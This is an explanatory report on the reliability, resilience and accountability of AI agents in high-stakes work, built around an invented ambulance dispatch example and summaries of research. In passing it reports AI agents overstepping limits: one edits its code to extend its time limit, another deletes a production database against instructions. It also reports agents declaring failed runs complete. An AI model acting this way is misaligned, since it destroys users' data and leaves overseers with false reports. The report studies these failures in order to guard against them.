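# Resilience and accountability in organisations that rely on high-stakes AI agents

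## What surrounds an AI agent, and why it matters

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that it uses to pursue a goal over several steps and change things outside the conversation. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Organisations now give agents work in which one mistake can injure someone or destroy records. How much harm a mistake does depends on the model, but also on the data the agent reads, the permissions it has, the people who watch it and the contracts that set out who is responsible for what.

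### A dispatch room

In this invented example, a city's ambulance service buys an agent for its emergency dispatch room. The agent reads incoming calls, ambulance positions and weather reports, and advises the dispatchers on which calls are likely to get worse. It can also move an idle ambulance to another district without asking, as long as at least one idle ambulance stays behind. It can only make suggestions about ambulances already on their way to a patient.

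At 18:10 on a Friday, a football crowd is gathering in the south of the city. The model estimates a 70% chance that the south will need another ambulance within the hour. This estimate is sound because the south needed one on about seven in ten past match days. The vehicle feed shows two idle ambulances in the north, numbers 4 and 7, and the agent plans to send number 4 south.

The feed shows Number 7 as idle, but its crew picked up a patient three minutes ago. The mobile link that carries crew status to the dispatch room has stalled, so the feed still shows the last status it received. The agent calls a tool that sends move orders to the screens in the ambulances. Before the order goes out, a permission check counts the idle ambulances that would remain in the north. The check uses the same feed as the model, so it counts Number 7 as the one remaining idle ambulance, and Number 4 is sent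 south.

A notice appears on the dispatcher's screen, with a button that cancels the move if she presses it within sixty seconds. She is talking a caller through chest compressions and does not look up. The shift supervisor has the authority to suspend the agent, but receives a summary of its moves only once an hour. At 18:25 a man in the north collapses. The nearest free ambulance takes fourteen minutes to reach him, but number 4 would have taken five.

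The next morning the managers check the contract, which requires the supplier to correct faults in the model. The supplier replies that the model had none. The south did need the extra ambulance. The city owns the vehicle feed and rents the mobile link from a telecoms company. The city also wrote the rule about one idle ambulance, the supplier programmed the check and chose to run it on data from the feed, and the dispatcher had a cancel button.

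A better estimate of demand would have changed nothing here. A feed that showed how old its data was, or a check that used the crews' radio log, would have kept number 4 in the north without any change to the model. The model still matters, because a more careful agent might have noticed that no vehicle in the north had sent an update for three minutes.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites real incidents in which deployed agents deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The agents could do this because someone had given them tools for irreversible actions. Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, but that whether harm follows depends on the tools it can use.

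### The terms

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Stein divides these tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. In the dispatch room, the agent uses the vehicle feed for perception, and the move order is an action. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe such a system as repeating a cycle in which it observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory. Errors can build up from one cycle to the next. If the link had stayed down, the agent would have begun its next cycle on the false assumption that the north still had cover.

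The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts it to work in an organisation and sets its permissions. One product can have several developers, since the supplier of an ambulance dispatch agent often builds it on a language model that another company trained. The European Union's AI Act calls the two roles "provider" and "deployer", and *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026) describes them as developers and users. The "user" in that sense is the ambulance service, not the dispatcher it employs, who did not choose the agent or set its limits.

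An AI agent forms a socio-technical system with the software, people, rules and organisations that work with it to produce an outcome. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) hold that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms jointly produce an agent's behaviour. Al-Refai and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. They hold that nobody can judge trustworthiness from the model alone, because it depends on the timing, safety and resource limits of the place where the agent works. If everything contributed to the outcome, it is easy to conclude that nothing in particular needs fixing. The term is therefore useful only when an analyst can trace a failure through named parts, as with the stalled link and the check that relied on it.

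A use of AI is high-stakes if one failure can cause serious or lasting harm to people, property or an essential service. The label applies to individual uses, not whole sectors. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations mostly support their less risky tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Similarly, an agent that moves ambulances is high-stakes, while one that drafts the dispatch room's holiday rota is not. The EU's AI Act lists systems that classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities as high-risk, according to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). After an amendment in 2026, the obligations for uses on that list will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

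### Handing over the choice of method

A driver who follows a navigation app delegates route-finding and knows what kind of result to expect. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user of an AI agent delegates both the action and discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow.

Suppose the city tells its agent to keep response times down. The agent could move idle ambulances. It could also advise dispatchers to rank doubtful calls lower, so that those calls no longer count towards the target. Both would improve the measured response times, but whoever wrote the goal probably had only the first in mind.

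Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The model turns the goal into a plan, a layer of tools turns the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong by itself. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The team had set a limit on how long an experiment could run. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. To catch this, someone had to ask whether the edit was acceptable, because checking that each tool had worked properly would not have revealed the problem.

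Two researchers did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents complete analyses in a way scientists would accept. They distinguish a method, which a profession has agreed on and can defend, from an agent's working, which may include shortcuts and improvised steps that leave no trace in the result. An ambulance service's triage protocol is a method in this sense. An agent may reach a good allocation by a different route, but nobody can compare that route with the protocol unless the steps are recorded. Fieldwork of this kind is good for showing how the gap between method and working arises, but it cannot show how often that gap does harm.

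### How widely agents act

Stein tracked 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a rough proxy for use because they count installations, and about nine tenths of them are of software and IT tools. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, but finance is the exception. The number of published tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

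Anthropic studied individual actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its business customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are only partly reassuring, because 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. They also cover only one company's models, and one of those models did the classifying. Counting by call also understates the share of jobs that include an irreversible action. If an agent makes 99 harmless calls and then sends a customer an email it cannot take back, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, although the whole job ended in something irreversible.

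Surveys of organisations show a similar pattern, though they define agents more loosely. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents in some form, but only 23% had got past the pilot stage. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, gives newer figures for large companies of all kinds. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, reports that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used some form of AI in June 2026, but its list of technologies doesn't include agents.

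### Two questions

Can the system take a surprise without serious harm? And when it cannot, is it clear who must answer?

Whether the city gets through a small surprise, such as a stalled data link on a match day, depends on resilience, the ability of the whole system to keep its essential functions going and to recover. An accurate model is not enough to ensure this, even if it is also reliable, which roughly means that it behaves consistently and predictably. A standing arrangement to borrow an ambulance from the next county might have saved the man in the north, and no test of the model would have revealed that the arrangement was missing.

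Accountability means that someone must explain what they did to a body that can question and judge it. In the example, the supplier, the telecoms company, the managers and the dispatcher can each blame one of the others. Responsibility is unsettled in finance too. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of the firms and 16% of their AI vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case, which in practice is likely to mean deciding after harm has occurred.

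The answers affect each other. If the ambulance service blames the dispatcher and leaves it there, nobody has much reason to fix the feed.

Companies that sell this technology now talk in similar terms. In *AI Resilience is Won Before Runtime*, a blog post for the technology firm Insight, Gentry (2026) imagines a police dispatch room with an agent that only makes recommendations. Gentry asks whether the overall system can absorb uncertainty, and whether accountability is clear when it fails to. The post presents no data, so it is evidence only of how the industry frames the problem.

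### How three fields have understood failure

Researchers had been working on parts of this before there were language-model agents to deploy, and they meant different things by failure. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, compared three communities. They split failure into robustness, which for them is how likely a system is to fail, and resiliency, which is whether it can fail safely. (Al-Refai and colleagues ask for more than safe failure: a system should also recover and adapt.)

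On their account, AI safety researchers mostly try to prevent failure by design. They worry most about a mismatch between the objective that designers intended and the one that the system optimises. If the design fails, they can only switch the system off. A researcher from this tradition would ask whether the city really wants a low average response time, since an agent can lower the average by leaving a quiet district without cover. This part of the comparison is out of date, because the field now does a good deal of work on containing models that may misbehave.

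Fairness researchers expect some failure, because ideas such as fairness and equity resist exact definition. Their remedy is contestability, which means that people must be able to challenge a result and get the system changed. Where that cannot happen safely, they are prepared to conclude that nobody should use machine learning for the purpose. For the dispatch room, they would want to hear from residents of the north, particularly if their ambulance goes south on every match day.

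Dean and colleagues discuss control engineering through its work on robots and other machines that operate around people. Engineers in this field want systems that seldom fail and that fail safely when they do. They make each part unlikely to fail, and they add redundancy so that several parts are unlikely to fail at once. If the vehicle feed and an independent permission check are each down for one hour in a thousand, both are down together for one hour in a million. But the check in the dispatch room was not independent, because it used the feed. It failed whenever the feed did, so both were down together for one hour in a thousand.

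Certification in this tradition also requires engineers to describe the environment completely and list every way the system can fail. This is hard when an agent is given discretion, because it chooses its method after the engineers have finished their list.

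## Why an accurate agent can still be unreliable

A tester can run an agent many times and measure what it does, even though nobody can list in advance every way an agent with discretion might fail. Most tests report only accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right on average. A bank cannot tell from that figure alone whether the agent would get the same task right tomorrow, or whether a dropped connection would make it fail. Nor can the bank tell whether the agent gives any warning of its mistakes, or how bad those mistakes are.

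Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have asked such questions for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI agents. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1.

### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, even though the request and the policy are the same each time. They also check whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, which matters to an auditor, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

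Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that it keeps when conditions change. Testers change the conditions by making tools fail, supplying data in an unfamiliar format, and wording the same request differently. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% when tools fail scores 0.9. Because the testers choose the changes, the score covers only those they foresaw.

Predictability concerns the confidence an agent reports in its own work. A well-calibrated agent gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. To measure it, testers pair each success with each failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the failures.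 An organisation that wants its agent to ask for help when unsure therefore needs discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average, over all tasks, of the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure).

Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the breaches are. Multiplying the two gives a measure of risk, and the safety score is 1 minus that risk. One agent on the Princeton team's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1. Its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.97, which looks high for an agent that broke rules that often. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, a plain average of the other three dimensions, because an average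 can hide a rare catastrophe.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

The formula for consistent outcomes is short:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on a single task. The task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), because its behaviour is equally consistent in both cases. It scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

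Suppose two agents are both 90% accurate. The steady agent solves the same 90% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the other 10%. Every task scores 1, so the agent's consistency is 1. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, so its consistency is 0.64. Over five attempts, the steady agent solves 90% of the tasks every time, while the erratic agent solves only about 59% of them every time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

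A deployer who has tested the steady agent knows which tasks to give to a person, but the erratic agent might fail at any task. The erratic agent does have an advantage if something can check its results. With two attempts at each task, it would solve 99% of them at least once, while the steady agent would still fail the same one in ten. Retrying suits computer code, which a developer can test before anyone uses it, but not moving ambulances, where every attempt has effects of its own.

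An agent can be highly consistent and still perform poorly. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks, yet it ranks fifth for outcome consistency because it fails so consistently.

The first version of the paper had a mistake in this formula, as Princeton explains on the tracker. With five runs per task, any task on which the runs disagreed scored 0, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. Four out of five now scores 0.36. Consistency figures from the early version are therefore too low. The corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. Measured over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because some of its tasks would look steadier by chance than they are.

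### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and must follow the airline's policies. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

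Each model attempted every task five times. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tool calls fail with probability 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for broken rules.

Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach on τ-bench. Consistency hardly changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one.

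Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside a model's least confident answers usually worked no better than setting aside answers at random. In the tracker's figures, the three most accurate agents were right 79% or 80% of the time and had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, where higher is better. Each would have scored higher by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, since an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84.

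Most models handled failing tools and altered formats so well that these robustness tests hardly distinguished between them. Rewording the request caused more trouble, which is odd, since a timeout seems like a bigger disturbance. The way the team injected the faults may partly explain this. In the code printed in the paper, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the experiment ran that way, the test was mild, because only about one fault in ten reached the agent, affecting about one tool call in fifty.

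The main result, that reliability lags behind accuracy, also calls for some caution. The two are measured on different scales. The agent with 16.7% accuracy already has an overall reliability score of 0.69, and the best agent reaches only 0.87, so reliability had less room to rise. The six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the six highest reliability scores, so better models do tend to be more reliable. The study shows that the improvement is uneven, and that a deployer who looks only at accuracy will miss the dimensions that have not improved.

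The team acknowledges several limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. An AI judge decided which rules the agents had broken. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks. It used 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one accounts for nearly 4% of the score on that benchmark.

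Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several public failures, including when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database against instructions. The claim is plausible, but it rests on matching each incident to a metric after the fact.

### Newer models

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and repeated each task 20 times. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their makers have since released stronger ones. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records exactly as they should be, with nothing missing or extra. Four of the 18 models show how much accuracy and consistency can differ.

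| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly equal in accuracy, but Claude Opus 5 solved almost twice as many tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra is close to the steady agent, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, is close to the erratic one. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the tasks at least once, but a company could have relied on it for only 68. The simulated customer worded its replies a little differently on each attempt, so these figures also reflect some sensitivity to wording.

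The results also suggest that consistency has begun to improve. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model in the same test, solved an average of 163 tasks per round and solved 70 tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 337 and solved 241 every time. Tasks solved every time therefore rose from 43% of the average to about 71%. The trend is not steady, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, solved only 82 tasks all 20 times.

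Results from programming are similar. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks, selected because they were hard for the best current models. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra fully solved more tasks on all five attempts (15 against 9). The better choice depends on whether the user can discard a bad attempt.

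An agent may be unstable on only some of its tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet got varying results on only a quarter of 87 tasks and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. But of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. By repeating each test, a deployer can find the inconsistent tasks and keep them away from the agent, instead of counting some of them as solved after a single run.

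Slightly older evidence suggests that agents are poor at reporting their own failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, describes a study of ten models from different developers. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Would enough accuracy settle the matter?

Reliability needs to be measured separately because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as the steady and the erratic agent do. Better models would remove this need if they became perfect, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could always report full confidence and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. They expect agents to keep falling short, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

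That last point is weak, because a harder benchmark doesn't make a hospital's routine tasks harder, and an agent might well come close to perfection on those. For consistency, the objection has some force even before an agent gets that close, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At any given accuracy, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, as the erratic agent does. A 90% accurate agent therefore cannot score below 0.64 for consistency, and a 99% accurate one cannot score below 0.96.

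High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because testers usually measure accuracy under normal conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents on plain tasks and on versions of the same tasks with hazards added. The five models that did best on the plain tasks solved 92.9% of them, but only 46.3% of the hazardous versions. Trying again did not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the plain tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with four attempts.

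The objection does not apply to safety either, and Rabanser and colleagues concede more than they need to on this point. In one of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. A test that checks only the final state of the booking would count this as a success. An agent could score 100% on such a test and still leave customers' accounts open to anyone who guesses a reference.

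### From errors to lasting damage

Rabanser and colleagues leave repair time out of their metrics because it depends on the infrastructure around an agent. This makes sense for comparing models, but an organisation bears whatever harm remains after its checks have stopped some errors and its staff have corrected others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes test reports that give an agent's consistency and robustness alongside the number of prohibited actions that controls blocked, whether recovery succeeded and how long it took to reach a safe state. The reports would keep each measure separate, and the organisation would set minimum acceptable results before testing began.

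A simple formula connects the two sides:

rate of lasting damage = error rate × share of errors not blocked × share of the remaining errors not recovered

Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its actions, nothing blocks the errors, and staff undo half of them. The rate of lasting damage is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, or 1% of actions, which is 100 cases in every 10,000 actions. A model that makes half as many errors reduces this to 50 cases. Keeping the original model and raising the share of errors that staff undo from 50% to 95% reduces it to 10.

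Better recovery helps so much in this example because it cuts the share of errors that staff fail to undo tenfold, from 50% to 5%. To match that, the developer would have to cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.2%. Which is easier depends on the work. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo the nine minutes that the man in the north lost waiting for an ambulance. The formula also gives every case of lasting damage the same weight, so an organisation must separately consider how severe each one would be.

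If the three factors depend on one another, multiplying figures from separate tests gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a 2% error rate, a permission check stops 90% of errors in testing, and half of the remaining errors are recovered. The rate of lasting damage should then be 0.1%. But if half of the agent's errors in use come from a stalled data feed, and the check reads the same feed, as it did in the dispatch room, the check stops none of those errors and only 45% of errors overall. The rate of lasting damage is then 0.55%, more than five times the estimate. Recovery can also fail in this way, for instance if the agent can delete the backups along with the data. Rabanser and colleagues raise a related worry that an AI agent monitoring another may share its weaknesses.

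Improving the model can also change the other factors. The 0.5% figure for the better model assumes that its errors are as easy to undo as the old model's. If the new model avoids only the simple slips that staff used to catch and correct, its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but lasting damage stays at 1% of actions because nobody can undo the errors that remain.

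## What resilience means

Quick repair can reduce lasting damage as much as a better model can, but people mean more than repair when they call an organisation resilient. David Woods (2015) called the word "hyper-popular" in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, and sorted its technical uses into four concepts. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when something surprises them.

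Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. Robustness is the ability to keep working under foreseen disturbances. Graceful extensibility, Woods's term, is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting for years as new kinds of surprise replace old ones.

Strengthening one kind of resilience can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound.

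### A storm in the dispatch room

Suppose a storm hits the city that bought the ambulance agent. On a normal evening the dispatch room takes 20 calls an hour, and its five dispatchers can handle 40 with the agent's help. At nine o'clock calls triple to 60 an hour and the vehicle feed fails. The dispatchers now have to radio each crew to ask where it is, so they can handle only 30 calls an hour. By midnight 90 callers are waiting.

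Then the storm passes and technicians restore the feed. Calls fall back to 20 an hour, the dispatchers can again handle 40, and they clear the queue by half past four. By breakfast everything works as it did the day before, so the city has rebounded well. But if the dispatchers took calls in order, someone who reported a stroke at eleven waited nearly two hours.

More robustness would have helped somewhat that night. If the city had paid for a second data link, the feed would have stayed up and the room could have kept handling 40 calls an hour, which is twice the normal number and what the city had planned for. But calls tripled to 60 an hour, so the queue would still have grown by 20 an hour.

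Graceful extensibility could have kept the room from falling behind that night, even without the second link. Suppose the supervisor takes steps that were not in the plan. She asks hospital nurses to ring back callers with minor injuries, which takes 25 calls an hour off the room, and persuades the next county to answer another 10. She also stops the agent from moving ambulances and has it summarise incoming calls instead. Together they can now deal with 65 calls an hour, and the queue stops growing.

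Sustained adaptability takes years to show. Suppose the city then has three quiet winters. The agent takes over more of the routine work, the supervisor retires and nobody replaces her, and the nurses who helped move to other jobs. The city can no longer stretch as well as it once did. To keep that ability, it would have had to notice the decline, make dispatchers practise working by radio, and renew its arrangement with the county before the next storm.

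In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Erik Hollnagel (2009) offered a single working definition instead. A resilient system can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, so that it keeps performing as required, both after a major mishap and under continuous stress. Adjusting beforehand can make recovery unnecessary. If the supervisor reads the forecast at noon and has extra staff in place by six, a queue may never form. But the definition leaves open who decides what is "required". The same night could count as a success under a target for average answering time and a failure under a rule that strokes come first, or the reverse.

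### Brittleness, saturation and margin for manoeuvre

Brittleness is the opposite of graceful extensibility. Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes it as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. The simplest model of a queue shows how sudden this can be. It treats the dispatch room as a single desk that takes one call at a time, with calls arriving at random:

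average minutes per call, including the wait = 60 ÷ (calls the room can handle per hour − calls arriving per hour)

Delays grow faster as an organisation nears its capacity. If it can handle 40 calls an hour and 20 arrive, each call takes three minutes on average. The average rises to six minutes at 30 calls an hour, 15 minutes at 36 and an hour at 39. Above 40, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

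At that point the room is saturated, meaning that current demands have used up all its capacity to respond to the next event. The margin for manoeuvre is the capacity left before saturation. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, a study of hospital emergency departments, Stephens, Woods and colleagues define this margin as a cushion of possible actions and extra resources that lets a system keep functioning under unexpected demands. It shrinks when demand rises or capacity falls. Thirty-six calls an hour is manageable while the feed works, but too many once it fails and the room can handle only 30.

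Woods therefore suggests that organisations track the risk of saturation by comparing their remaining capacity with what current and coming events will need. This is hard because the limits change and the people in charge tend to overestimate how far away they are. Managers are also constantly tempted to use up the margin. A manager looking for efficiency would probably be pleased with a room that takes 36 calls an hour, since its staff are busy 90% of the time. In *Resilience*, a keynote lecture on social and economic systems, Schweitzer (2026) says more generally that achieving peak performance often reduces resilience.

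### Three patterns of breakdown

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat identify three ways systems that normally adapt well can stop doing so. The first, decompensation, occurs when a system runs out of ways to respond as problems pile up. In urban firefighting, for example, a commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain will get them too late, so good commanders keep some crews in reserve.

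Automation can make decompensation harder to see because it compensates without visible signs of trouble until it no longer can. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, reports a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In some, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour and in doing so put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Similarly, as calls rise, a dispatch agent could cover each gap by moving an idle ambulance, keeping response times normal until no idle ambulances are left. An alarm on the number of idle ambulances would give the supervisor time to find more, whereas an alarm on response times would go off too late.

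In the second pattern, people work at cross-purposes. Each group makes decisions that are sensible locally but make things worse for the whole. Stephens and colleagues describe an intensive care unit that delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. A rule of one nurse per patient may have prompted this. The delays protected the unit's margin but used up the emergency department's. Other research has found that critically ill patients do worse when they wait for intensive care. Some emergency departments similarly used up other wards' margin by moving admitted patients into those wards' corridors without asking.

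Agents could easily repeat this. Suppose the hospital's agent holds beds free for its own surgical patients, and the ambulance service's agent sends patients wherever a bed looks free. As admissions rise, the hospital's agent holds back more beds, ambulances queue outside, and the ambulance service runs out of vehicles, even though both agents are meeting their targets. Stephens and colleagues also found a better arrangement, which would work for agents. One emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for patients waiting for a ward bed, and the wards agreed to staff it. An agent can only help in this way if somebody gives it a goal wider than its own unit's targets.

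The last pattern is getting stuck in an outdated approach. Woods's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Under pressure to keep to schedule, managers discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

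For the dispatch agent, this might begin when the football club moves to a stadium in the east. The agent keeps sending ambulances south on match days, and dispatchers cancel more and more of its moves. The cancellations are evidence that conditions have changed, but managers may take them as a sign that dispatchers distrust the agent, and tell dispatchers to cancel less. Woods, in *Resilience is a Verb*, says organisations commonly treat surprises as failures to follow the plan and respond by demanding stricter compliance.

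### Attempts to measure resilience in agents

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) quantifies three of Woods's four senses of resilience. The researchers tested ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects, and disturbed the runs by changing the surroundings or the instructions.

They measured rebound by recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk involved in getting a robot back on course, relative to the work it still had to do. They measured robustness by instability, which is how much the course of a run changes after a small change in the instructions or conditions. For graceful extensibility, they raised the level of stress from 0 to 1 and recorded a method's stress capacity, the highest level at which it still met minimum standards.

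| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion needs almost five times as much extra work to recover. InnerMono is the steadiest of the ten methods, but it is also among those that need more extra work to recover. Improving one quality could also harm another. A change meant to help robots under heavy stress raised task completion from 83% to 92%, but also raised the measure of extra recovery work from 37 to 100.

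The numbers for rebound are the most convincing. Stress capacity matches Woods's idea of graceful extensibility less well, because the testers chose the kinds of stress in advance and the robot could not ask anyone for help. It is closer to robustness over a wider range. A high stress capacity also does not mean that a robot performs well, since CycleVLA scores 0.72 but fails more than three quarters of its tasks. The researchers left out sustained adaptability, which is hard to observe within a single run.

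*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The players picked apples from six shared trees. Apples grew back, but a tree died if someone took its last one. A programmed player harvested greedily throughout, and the game also removed apples at random. The nine scenarios varied how many times this removal happened (one, two or three) and the chance of losing each exposed apple (30%, 50% or 70%). Only some groups could communicate.

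The resilience score compares each group with the same undisturbed baseline on apples left, trees left, equality and how regularly players ate. A score of 1 matches the baseline. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four results. A single low result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average, so a group cannot make up for dead trees by sharing the last apples fairly. For example, a group with three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 gets 0.57, where an ordinary average would give 0.81.

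People scored high in all nine scenarios, whether or not they could communicate. The agents did much worse as the shocks grew. Messages helped them, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe. The agents typically used up all the apples before the game ended at around 250 steps, so only people played a version four times as long. With communication, people scored above 0.79 in every scenario of the longer version.

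This test measures robustness and rebound in a single score. The score may also reflect some graceful extensibility, because the researchers suspect that players worked together to keep the greedy player away from the trees, but it cannot distinguish that from players eating less. Everyone played the scenarios from mildest to harshest, so practice may explain part of why people held up so well. GPT-4 is also too old for the result to be strong evidence of how current agents would do.

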